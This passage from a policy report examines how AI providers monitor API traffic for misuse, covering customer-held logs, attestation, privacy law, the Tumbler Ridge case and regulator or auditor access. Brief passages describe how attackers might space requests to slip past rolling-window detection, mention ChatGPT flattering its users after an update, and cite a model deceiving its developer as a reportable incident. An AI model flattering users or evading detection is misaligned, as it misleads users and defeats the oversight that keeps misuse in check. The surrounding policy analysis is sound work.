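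A dishonest customer might also delete its logs or withdraw the key. Anthropic calls the stored records "Sealed Safety Data", which suggests some protection against tampering. Its API already rejects requests for its most capable models from organisations that don't meet the retention requirement, and it could presumably do the same when records disappear.

OpenAI can still suspend accounts, but it has little evidence for deciding which ones. In the earlier example with 10 million conversations, two automated checks left 81 true flags and about 100 false ones for a person to review. OpenAI's staff couldn't tell them apart from a category and a severity, because a penetration tester and a criminal hacker might both be flagged as "cyberattack, high". If OpenAI suspended every flagged account, more than half of its suspensions would be mistakes. If it waited for customers to send evidence, those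 misusing the model would have no reason to send it quickly. OpenAI will probably act quickly only on the most severe signals or on repeated ones.

Both systems also make it harder for investigators to learn from what they find. Anthropic's threat reports depend on people who read the operators' messages, noticed mistakes in them and traced the operators to an institution. Under EFS, investigators can't read those messages unless the customer shares them. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also doesn't use the data to train its classifiers.

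Attackers who spread their work over several customers may gain the most. Anthropic says that detection requires comparing data "across time and accounts", but it doesn't explain whether its software can compare one company's logs with another's. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic could easily match an attacker's requests on Bedrock with those on Anthropic's own API where each company runs the safeguards for its own service. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic also hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window. If it were 30 days, an attacker could take one step every five weeks, so that no two fell in the same window. Keeping the length secret makes this harder, but it also keeps customers from judging how well they are protected.

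If the drafting application used EFS, its developer would hold the contracts with the law firms and receive the alerts, so the developer's staff might have to read a lawyer's confidential work to clear a false alarm. The law firm may be as unwilling to show that work to the developer as to Anthropic. Anthropic says it is working on support for products that serve EFS-eligible customers.

### Who can check the software?

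*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that anyone who sends private data to an AI service deserves to know where the company stores the data, for how long, and what it does with it. Customer-held logs answer much of the question about storage, but what the company does with the data is far harder to check.

Under Anthropic's general scheme for customer-managed encryption keys, every operation Anthropic performs with a customer's key appears in the customer's cloud audit log. If the log showed thousands of decryptions at a time when the monitoring software had no reason to run, the customer could ask why. But the log can't show what happened to the text after decryption. A program that only returned a label could leave the same entries as one that also copied the whole contract.

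The keys also protect only the stored copy, not the text the model processes. OpenAI says its staff can't read content in its storage option because they don't have the keys. That protects content better than a rule against looking, but the customer still has to trust OpenAI about what its servers do while the model runs.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of a processor, could reduce the trust required. The chip encrypts the program's memory and decrypts it only for that program, so even the people who operate the machine can't easily see the data inside.

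Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running there. Applied to misuse monitoring, it could work as follows:

1. The provider shows its monitoring program to the customer or to an auditor, who computes its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the program.
2. The provider loads the program into the protected area. The chip computes the fingerprint again and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built in.
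3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.
4. If they match, it releases the key for the logs to that program alone.

The customer would then notice if the provider replaced the agreed program with one that copies prompts. But attestation proves only which program is running, not that it is harmless. Someone competent has to read the program and check what it can send out.

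A narrow safety signal makes that check easier. If the program can report only one of 20 categories and one of four severity levels, each signal has 80 possible values, which is about as much information as one typed character. Smuggling out the drafting application's 800 tokens of instructions would take hundreds or thousands of signals, and the customer might notice. A free-text summary has no such limit, and the attacks on a copy of Clio showed how private details can slip into one.

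In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that these techniques can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. Tetali calls this an open area and lists unsolved problems, including where to draw the boundary of what the customer must trust and how to handle appeals, incidents and software updates.

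A provider that discovers a new attack may want to change its monitoring program within the hour, but every change produces a new fingerprint. If 100 banks each have to inspect the new version, the attacker has plenty of time to act. If they approve every update automatically, the check provides little protection. An independent auditor could inspect updates for all of them, but the banks would have to trust the auditor, and the auditor would have to work quickly.

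Deciding what to put inside the protected area is also difficult. If it contains only the monitoring program, the customer learns nothing about what happens on the servers that run the model, which see the same text. Protecting those servers as well means checking a much larger system that changes more often. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected areas, in some cases by tampering with the hardware. Tampering is a concern here because the provider or its cloud partner physically controls the machines.

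Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement mentions confidential computing or attestation. OpenAI may be planning to use them, given Tetali's work, but for now customers of both companies rely mainly on contracts, audit logs and the companies' assurances.

### What remains of the competitive worry

Customer-held logs address one of a developer's fears and offer a protection that Amazon's sellers never had. If the system works as described, a product manager at OpenAI or Anthropic can't find the drafting application's instructions in a safety log, and neither can a safety reviewer who later moves to the product team.

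The provider still has the billing records, which show the developer's spending, growth and choice of models. If the developer sends "user profiles", Anthropic keeps that information about the developer's end customers until the developer deletes it, with or without EFS.

Safety signals add a little to this. Suppose a start-up builds a tool for testing companies' defences, and its account produces 50 "cyberattack" flags a week in March and 500 a week in June. OpenAI would see no prompts, but it could infer that the tool had gained users. It would need to see the rise to ask whether those users were criminals, but it also sells its own AI tools for security work.

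## What limits does privacy law put on monitoring?

European law limits what a provider may do with personal data it holds, while American law mostly limits who the provider may give it to. Both allow a provider to look for misuse, but they affect how much text it can keep for that purpose and what happens when a court or the police ask to see it.

### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. It places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A "processor" handles the data for the controller and may act only on the controller's instructions.

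Suppose the law firm in the drafting example puts a supply contract through the application, and the contract names the people who negotiated it. The firm is the controller, the developer is its processor, and the model provider is a further processor that the developer hired. The provider may process those names to return a draft, but it can't decide on its own to use them for something else.

Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), these roles depend on what each company does, and the labels in a contract are not decisive. A processor that starts to set its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing and may also face penalties for exceeding its instructions. If the provider's product team searched stored contracts to learn which clauses buyers dispute, the provider would be the controller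 of any personal data it used. It would need its own legal basis and would normally have to inform the people named in the contracts, most of whom do not know it is involved.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, published guidance on such reuse in January 2022. A processor needs the client's written permission. The client can't give blanket permission and must first check that each new use is compatible with the original one. CNIL thought that improving a cloud service could pass this test, but that marketing would be less likely to.

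It is hard to say whether a provider that monitors for safety is acting as a processor or a controller. It could argue that it remains a processor, because its contract includes the checks and the GDPR obliges processors to keep data secure. That argument works well for a search for stolen login credentials, which protects the customer, but less well when the provider looks for weapons research by the customer's own users. In that case the provider has chosen the purpose, written the criteria and will decide whom to ban, which looks more like a controller's role, though no European court seems to have ruled on this for AI models.

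The GDPR also leaves out much of what worries developers. The drafting application's 800 tokens of instructions contain no personal data, and neither does a count of 40,000 requests from a company's account. A provider that studied them to design a rival product might breach its contract or trade-secret law, but probably not the GDPR.

### How much monitoring is necessary?

Two GDPR principles apply directly to misuse monitoring. Purpose limitation means a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not use it in a way incompatible with them. Data minimisation means it may process only the personal data it needs for those purposes.

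"Safety" by itself is probably too vague a purpose. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions under a parallel law, found a similar problem with the European Commission's use of Microsoft office software. The contract didn't specify clearly enough which personal data would be collected and why. The Commission changed its arrangements, and the supervisor closed the case in July 2025.

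A provider acting as a controller would probably rely on its "legitimate interests" to justify monitoring. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board set out three conditions: the interest must be lawful and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. The first condition should be easy to meet, because the Board gave detecting fraudulent behaviour and improving threat detection as examples of possible legitimate interests.

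Necessity is harder to show. If a classifier can catch a kind of misuse in a single request, the provider can't easily justify storing the text afterward. Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. That is a good reason to store text, but it doesn't justify every retention period equally well. Detecting a slow espionage campaign might require 30 days of storage, while detecting an attacker who sends hundreds of versions of a forbidden request within an hour hardly would.

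The case for providers storing logs is weaker still if customers can store them instead. If Anthropic's software can detect the same misuse while a bank keeps the logs, a regulator could ask why Anthropic needs to store a similar customer's text. Anthropic could reply that its investigators learn things from the text that software misses, but it would have to show that this is worth the intrusion.

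Scanning to help the police is harder to justify. In July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial company cannot, in principle, rely on legitimate interests to collect data for detecting crimes unrelated to its business. A legal obligation could justify such collection. An AI provider has its own interest in finding people who break its rules, and the GDPR's preamble accepts that a company may report a possible crime to the authorities. But a provider that searched its traffic only to give the police leads would have trouble relying on legitimate interests.

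### American law and the exceptions for danger

The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses, so the limits on monitoring come mainly from contracts, along with state laws and rules for specific fields such as health care. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. A provider is often free to use business data internally in ways the contract doesn't mention.

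The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer communication or computing services to the public from disclosing the content of customers' communications, with exceptions. It doesn't stop a provider from reading what is stored on its own service. Two exceptions are particularly relevant to misuse:

- A provider may disclose content where necessary to protect its "rights or property".
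- It may give content to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury.

Both exceptions permit disclosure but don't require it. The emergency exception covers only American government bodies, so a provider may need another exception or an American intermediary to send a user's messages to a foreign police force. Metadata is easier to share. A provider can give another AI company a list of suspicious accounts without using either exception, but it can include the prompts only if one of the exceptions applies or the customer consents.

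Congress wrote the law long before language models, and how well it covers them is unclear. Its definition of a computing service includes "processing", which seems to describe a model API. But the ban on disclosure applies to these services only if the provider isn't authorised to access the text to provide other services. A developer might therefore lose some of the law's protection by signing a contract that gives the provider broad rights over its prompts.

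Child sexual abuse material is the main exception to this voluntary approach. A provider that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and preserve the reported content for a year. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The law explicitly doesn't require providers to search for the material. OpenAI chooses to scan images, and it must report any apparent abuse material it finds, even when the customer has zero data retention (ZDR).

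### Why it matters who ordered the search

Congress had a constitutional reason to require reports without requiring searches. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to read private messages. It restricts a private company only when the company acts as the government's agent. To decide whether it did, courts typically ask whether the government encouraged or knew of the search, and whether the company meant to help the police or had its own reasons.

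In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched the hash, or digital fingerprint, of an image attached to an email to known abuse material. AOL sent NCMEC the email and all four attached images, and an analyst there opened everything without a warrant. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least a government agent, because Congress had given it special law-enforcement powers. The analyst had also gone further than AOL, whose software had matched one image without anyone reading the email. The defendant still lost, because the courts later accepted that the analyst had acted in good faith.

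Later rulings have mostly treated the companies themselves as private searchers. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court found that Google scanned files for its own reasons and that its duty to report did not require it to search. *United States v. Rosenow* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about Yahoo and Facebook, even though both had been in contact with law enforcement.

Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files that matched known images but that no one at Google had looked at. *Miller* allowed an officer to open them without a warrant, while *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and *United States v. Maher* (2024) required one. In *Maher*, the court also held that Google's terms, which warned that it might review content, didn't remove the user's expectation of privacy against the government.

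These cases fit AI services only partly. A hash match makes it nearly certain that a file is identical to one that somebody has already examined. A classifier's label on a conversation, such as "attack planning, high", is a guess about text that perhaps nobody has read. Even the reasoning in *Miller*, which relied on the reliability of hash matching, would therefore give the police a weak basis for reading that conversation without a warrant. If an employee of the provider had already read it, the police could probably read the same passages without one. OpenAI's plan to keep its staff from reading customers' text could therefore also limit what the police receive without a warrant.

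If a law ordered AI companies to search all traffic for planned attacks, courts would be more likely to treat each search as the government's own than if the companies chose to search, and defendants would ask them to exclude the evidence. Strong government encouragement might have the same effect. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed but did not require railways to carry out, because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made clear that it wanted them. But the Court upheld the tests as a reasonable safety measure, and a narrow search for biological weapons might survive on similar grounds.

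Excluding evidence affects a criminal trial, not a provider's decision to ban an account. The state-agent problem may therefore matter less to a company that mainly wants to stop an attack than to a prosecutor.

### The New York Times and the deleted chats

Monitoring logs can also become evidence in disputes unrelated to safety. In May 2025, in the copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers hoped the logs would show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. According to the law firm Duane Morris's summary, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can be critical once litigation begins, and that it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

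OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the order an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy commitments, and explained which services the order covered. A later order, described below, also required OpenAI to hand over chats.

| Service | Had to preserve logs in 2025 | Included in the later sample |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
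| ChatGPT Team | Yes | No |
| API, ordinary terms | Yes | No |
| API with ZDR | No | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |

If the drafting application had used OpenAI's API on ordinary terms, OpenAI would have had to keep months of the application's output instead of deleting it after 30 days. The law firms had no part in the dispute and might never have learned of it. With ZDR, OpenAI would have had nothing to preserve, which is a strong argument for ZDR. Customer-held logs don't avoid the problem, since a court can order a customer to preserve its own records too.

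OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving output from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had identified.

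In October 2025 OpenAI said it would not hand over the preserved data "at this time". The following month, Wang ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that almost all of them were irrelevant and offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant ones, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, which OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business, so ending the preservation order didn't protect those users. A court can order a provider to hand over logs even if the provider has promised to use them only for safety.

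### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. It was a consumer account, so OpenAI dealt with the user directly rather than through a developer.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described how the company handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to report it to the police. They banned it but did not report it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". In a statement quoted in *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, OpenAI said it had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities".

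OpenAI employees apparently disagreed about the decision. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that some employees considered alerting the authorities. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack. Once the shooter's name was public, it found a second account that its system for recognising banned users had missed.

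O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months before the letter. Reviewers no longer expect a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

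The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* on 10 June 2026. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the bill would require a regulated chatbot to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The chatbot's operator would have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria it uses, if any, for notifying the police, and how many times it notifies them. As introduced, the bill contains no explicit duty to report a threat to the police, though regulations could add further measures for such emergencies.

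The bill was still in committee in early December. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the responsible minister, Marc Miller, had cited Tumbler Ridge in defending it. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, the law professor Geist (2026) raised concerns with the committee, including how many issues the bill leaves to regulation.

The bill would reach API traffic only indirectly. Its chatbot duties fall on the operator of a publicly accessible service that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. If a developer built a companion app on GPT, the operator could therefore be the developer, with OpenAI only supplying the model. That makes some sense, because the developer may know who the user is, while OpenAI may see only a random identifier. But if the developer is careless, OpenAI may be the only company that notices a user's threat,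 and it may be unable to identify that user to the police.

### Should providers report earlier?

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The province's attorney general also said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has ruled on whether a call would have made a difference. After the attack, the RCMP said officers had visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once seized guns there, which were later returned to their owner. A report from OpenAI might have prompted police to look again, or they might have just filed it with the serious warnings they already had.

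CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, argues that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report and face no enforceable consequences when they get it wrong. There is a precedent for a legal duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. An AI company has a much more distant relationship with its users than a therapist has with patients, but the difference is smaller once trained reviewers have read an alarming conversation.

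*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article from the Epoch Times, warns that chatbot companies could become intermediaries between their users and the police. It argues that because the bill's duties are unclear and its penalties can reach 3% of global revenue, a company might restrict or report people mainly to protect itself. Someone with violent thoughts might then avoid telling a chatbot that could have directed them to help. Novelists and worried relatives who ask about violence could also be reported, and a visit from armed officers can be dangerous.

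Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 1,000 alarming accounts a year and five of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the reviewers report 20 users to the police, including one future attacker. Under a looser rule, they report 300, including four. The looser rule identifies three more attackers, but it also means reporting 277 more people who would not have hurt anyone. The looser rule is easier to defend if the police start by quietly checking their own records rather than by sending officers to the door.

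OpenAI's admission that it would now refer the account is good evidence that its old threshold was too high for this case. It doesn't show how many harmless users OpenAI refers under the new threshold. Bill C-34 would require companies to disclose how many reports they make, but as introduced it doesn't explicitly require them to find out how many were justified.

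## Who outside the provider should see usage data?

When a provider reports a dangerous user to the police, it hands over one person's messages. Regulators and researchers mostly want broader information, such as how often people try to misuse a model, which industries depend on it and how well the provider's safeguards work. Almost nobody outside the providers can get this information for API traffic.

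The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this kind of gap an "information asymmetry". Developers know things about their AI systems that outsiders don't, and commercial considerations often make it hard for them to share. This contributes to an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected in the meantime.

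Most of the report's examples concern how companies train and test models. Some of the evidence on those subjects doesn't exist yet, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will do. Evidence about usage is often easier to get. If a government wants to know whether more people are asking AI models how to attack a power station, the providers' records may already contain the answer.

### How little the companies disclose

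*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed measure of disclosure, scored 13 AI developers on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. More than half of the 2025 questions were new and some of the others were stricter, so part of the fall is probably due to a harder test.

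Five questions cover usage data, such as how much people use the model, what they use it for and in which countries. Seven cover impact, including which products and large customers rely on the model. The companies averaged 25% on usage data and 29% on impact.

| Developer | Usage data (out of 5) | Impact (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 5 | 6 |
| IBM | 4 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
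| Google | 0 | 2 |

IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored high even though both said they lacked information about how their customers use their models. A company can earn a point by saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it, so a high score doesn't mean that outsiders know how people use its models. None of the 13 companies gave detailed figures on total use of its main model. Anthropic might do better now, because Wan and colleagues collected most of their information in May and June 2025, before Anthropic began its voluntary reports on API traffic.

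The non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents from or about 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) and concluded that the public has more information about AI usage than ever. However, while providers report cases of child sexual abuse material, nobody outside these companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. It also found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead companies to disclose information in private.

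### What the law requires

These rules cover models and incidents much better than they cover API traffic.

| Rule | What companies must do | Does it reach API usage data? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitor products such as hiring tools after sale; report serious incidents | Mainly the product maker's own records, not the model provider's |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Track and report serious incidents; a voluntary code adds monitoring after release | Partly, mostly when the data relates to an incident |
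| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents to the state | No, only models and incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans; report safety incidents within 72 hours | No, only models and incidents |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Not by itself |

The EU comes closest to requiring providers to share usage data. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way for providers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Measure 3.5 of the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al.), which covers only the most advanced models, commits providers to monitor their models after release. They can choose among methods such as collecting users' complaints, paying people to find flaws and analysing logs in a way that protects privacy. A provider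 could therefore comply without showing its traffic data to anyone.

Providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says they should eventually include any patterns from their monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as figures on near misses. They have two days to make a first report if there is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a reasonable suspicion of one. But a fivefold rise in questions about attacking power stations would probably not count as a serious incident if no power station had been disrupted. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, from the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives providers some leeway.

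The European Commission also gained the power on 2 August 2026 to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could presumably request usage figures if it needed them to check whether a provider was meeting its duties.

The American state laws are narrower. California's law covers incidents such as a death or injury after someone steals a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers must report these incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Neither state requires a provider to report how customers use its API.

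On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. This implements an accord they signed with President Trump in September. Auditors could include misuse monitoring among the controls they test, which would be a real advance. But the minimum standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

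### Proposals for opening the records

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies with high-risk AI applications give outsiders secure access to event logs protected by differential privacy, traces of how the system handled requests, and a record of each model's version, training methods and known limitations. Academics could see limited samples, and accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements. Regulators could compel companies to hand over the rest. The law would protect participating companies and researchers from some lawsuits.

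Strauss and colleagues draw their evidence from 9,439 research papers on generative AI. Only 4% of the papers from five leading companies, and 6% of those from six American universities, dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medical use, misinformation or persuasion. They mostly blame commercial incentives, but the universities' figure is nearly as low. Universities might do more of this research if they had the data, though the study can't show that. The percentages are also rough, because they come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts only.

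In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) quotes OpenAI's later admission that it had no specific evaluations to track this behaviour after release. OpenAI had the conversations but wasn't looking for the problem, whereas an outside researcher with a sample of them might have looked for it.

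Strauss and colleagues compare their proposal to the reports that American banks must file about suspicious transactions. The comparison supports only part of the proposal, because banks send those reports to the government and may not reveal that they exist. This arrangement suits a criminal investigation much better than research. *OpenAI’s Telemetry* makes a more modest suggestion that a provider could meet Measure 3.5 by giving outsiders a limited view of records it already keeps. This would take little extra work, but the records would cover only what the provider had decided to measure.

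*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments start with a short list of figures, including total use, use by industry and region, and the numbers of refused requests and closed accounts. Governments would then connect these figures to evidence of harm. For example, if many employers screened CVs with the same two models and complaints about discrimination rose, a regulator who knew both facts could investigate whether the models were responsible.

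Governments could ask providers to share usage data, or require it by law. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and it can compel businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues warn that a voluntary system may get data mostly from companies that have good relations with the government.

Another option is to require usage figures in the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These reports are public, and companies face penalties for misleading investors in them. They would be a good place for figures such as revenue by product or dependence on a few large customers. But securities law covers what matters to investors, and a few hundred requests about power stations wouldn't affect a provider's revenue. Many private companies also don't have to file such reports.

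### One warning sign, three levels of access

Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a week (all figures here are invented). Weekly requests about attacking industrial control systems (the computers that run power stations, water plants and factories) rise from 200 to 1,000. A company that has launched a course for security engineers sends 600 of the extra 800, and students and hobbyists send 150 after a conference talk. The other 50 come from the only dangerous accounts, a dozen that keep asking about one model of water-pump controller.

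If the provider published a figure for industrial control systems, everyone could see that such requests had increased fivefold. Utilities might check their defences, or newspapers might start a scare over what turns out to be a training course. Nobody would notice the increase if the provider published only a figure for cybersecurity as a whole, because the extra 800 requests would add just 0.04% to the 2 million made each week.

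The provider could tell a regulator, in a confidential report, how many accounts were involved, which equipment their users asked about and how it had responded. If two other providers reported questions about the same controller, the regulator could connect the cases and warn water companies. But the regulator would see only what each provider had noticed and reported. If this provider had mistaken the dozen accounts for students' accounts, it might describe the whole increase as harmless.

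An auditor who ran queries on the provider's own systems could check that judgement. The auditor might exclude the training company, count the accounts that mentioned the controller and take away only the totals. The auditor could also estimate how many requests the provider had missed, and no provider has published even a rough estimate of that. Suppose the provider has stored 100,000 unflagged requests about industrial control systems, and the auditor reads a random 1,000 and finds three that the provider should have flagged. That suggests about 300 misses in total, although with so few cases the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 900.

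| Question | Public figures | Report to a regulator | Auditor's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did such requests increase? | Yes, if the category is narrow | Yes | Yes |
| Did one customer cause most of the increase? | No | If the provider checked | Yes |
| Did other providers see the same thing? | Only if they use the same categories | Yes, if they also report | No |
| How much did the provider miss? | No | No | Roughly |
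| Did anyone carry out an attack? | No | Perhaps, with reports from utilities | No |

The auditor's access is probably the most valuable, because without it nobody can tell whether the public figures and confidential reports are accurate. But an auditor who visits once a year may arrive months after an attack. Measures that protect customers' text from the provider's own staff also limit what an auditor can check at the provider. Zero data retention (ZDR) leaves little text to search, and the auditor can't see logs held by customers unless those customers agree.

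### What wider access could cost

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that usage figures by industry might show competitors where the gaps in the market are, but suggest that making some of this information public could help competition. The provider can already see those gaps, so publishing the figures would reduce its advantage over its customers. But many of the trade secrets in API traffic belong to developers, who might have no say in what the provider disclosed. Where one developer dominates a category, as Fortem did on Amazon, the provider could withhold the category's total, as statistical offices often do.

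Published figures can also expose individuals, as the attack on a copy of Clio showed. Differential privacy reduces this risk, but it can hide a small, sudden increase. At ε = 1, a standard method adds random noise of about one request to conceal whether a count includes one particular request. Concealing whether the count includes a customer that sends 600 requests takes about 600 times as much noise, which could hide a real increase of 800. A provider might therefore protect single requests in its public figures, withhold totals that one customer dominates, and leave more detailed questions to auditors.

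Small companies would find reporting harder to afford, but the rules could exempt them. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive most API fees, so rules that applied only to those three would cover most of that spending. They would cover less of the misuse if attackers moved to exempt providers. Regulators should also get figures from providers where possible, so that small developers don't have to classify their own traffic for the government.

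A provider that defines the categories can influence what the figures seem to show. It could count all 1,000 requests about industrial control systems as "security education" without stating anything plainly false. Stein and colleagues point out that a company that must report misuse has a reason to detect less of it. Common definitions from a regulator would make providers easier to compare, but the regulator might be slow to add new kinds of attack. An auditor could help by independently reclassifying a sample of requests.

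Governments could misuse the data too. A regulator that can demand any record could search for political critics as easily as for attackers. The banking model adds to this worry. Banks face penalties for failing to report and have legal protection when they report in good faith, so they have an incentive to report too much. In the United States, compulsory searches could also make providers agents of the state, which would raise constitutional problems.

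Regulators could do most of this work with usage totals, and a law could require them to get a warrant before asking for names. But governments are also large customers of AI companies. If confidential reports to the government were the only outside access, nobody independent would check how its agencies used these models. That is a strong reason to publish some figures and to keep the auditors independent of the government.

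### What developers don't know about the models

A provider can learn a lot about the businesses of developers who use its model, but those developers often know little about the model, even when the law holds them responsible for what it does.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this problem with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In their example, a company uses another company's model to build a tool that reads CVs, scores applicants and gives recruiters a shortlist. The EU AI Act treats such tools as high-risk, so the company that builds one must manage its risks, document how it works and show that it is accurate, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules. To comply, the company may need technical information that only the model provider has.

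Suppose the tool gives women lower scores for engineering jobs. The developer can find this out by testing the tool with matched CVs. But it can't easily tell whether the model's training data caused the problem, and an update to the model might undo any fix the developer makes.

The AI Act requires model providers to give some documentation to companies that build on their models, but it lets providers protect their trade secrets. Public information doesn't make up for what they leave out. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored only 15% on average for describing the properties of their training data. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI were among those that scored zero on information about the model itself. Six companies, including Amazon and Meta, published no policy on how they number and retire versions, which makes it harder for developers to know which version they are using. A large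 bank may be able to negotiate for more information, while a start-up may have to rely on its own tests.

Developers also can't see one another's failures. If forty hiring tools use the same model and each receives a few complaints, each developer may attribute them to chance. The provider might notice the pattern, and so might a regulator that received reports from all forty. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it. A provider could warn its other customers about such a fault without revealing anyone's instructions or documents.

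## Can safety use be allowed and competitive use forbidden?

A provider that looks for misuse will learn things that could help it compete with its customers. Other industries have had the same problem, and some of their rules let a company hold a rival's information but limit how the company uses it. Three such rules come from telephone networks, flight search and large online platforms. A fourth, for AI models, is only a proposal.

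### The telephone rule

American telephone companies have to cooperate with their competitors because calls pass between their networks and some companies resell service on a rival's lines. Since 1996, Section 222 of the Communications Act, titled *Privacy of customer information* in the US Code, has limited how they can use what they learn in the process. Under subsection (b), a carrier that receives another carrier's proprietary information to provide a telecommunications service may not use it for anything else, and the law specifically rules out using it for marketing.

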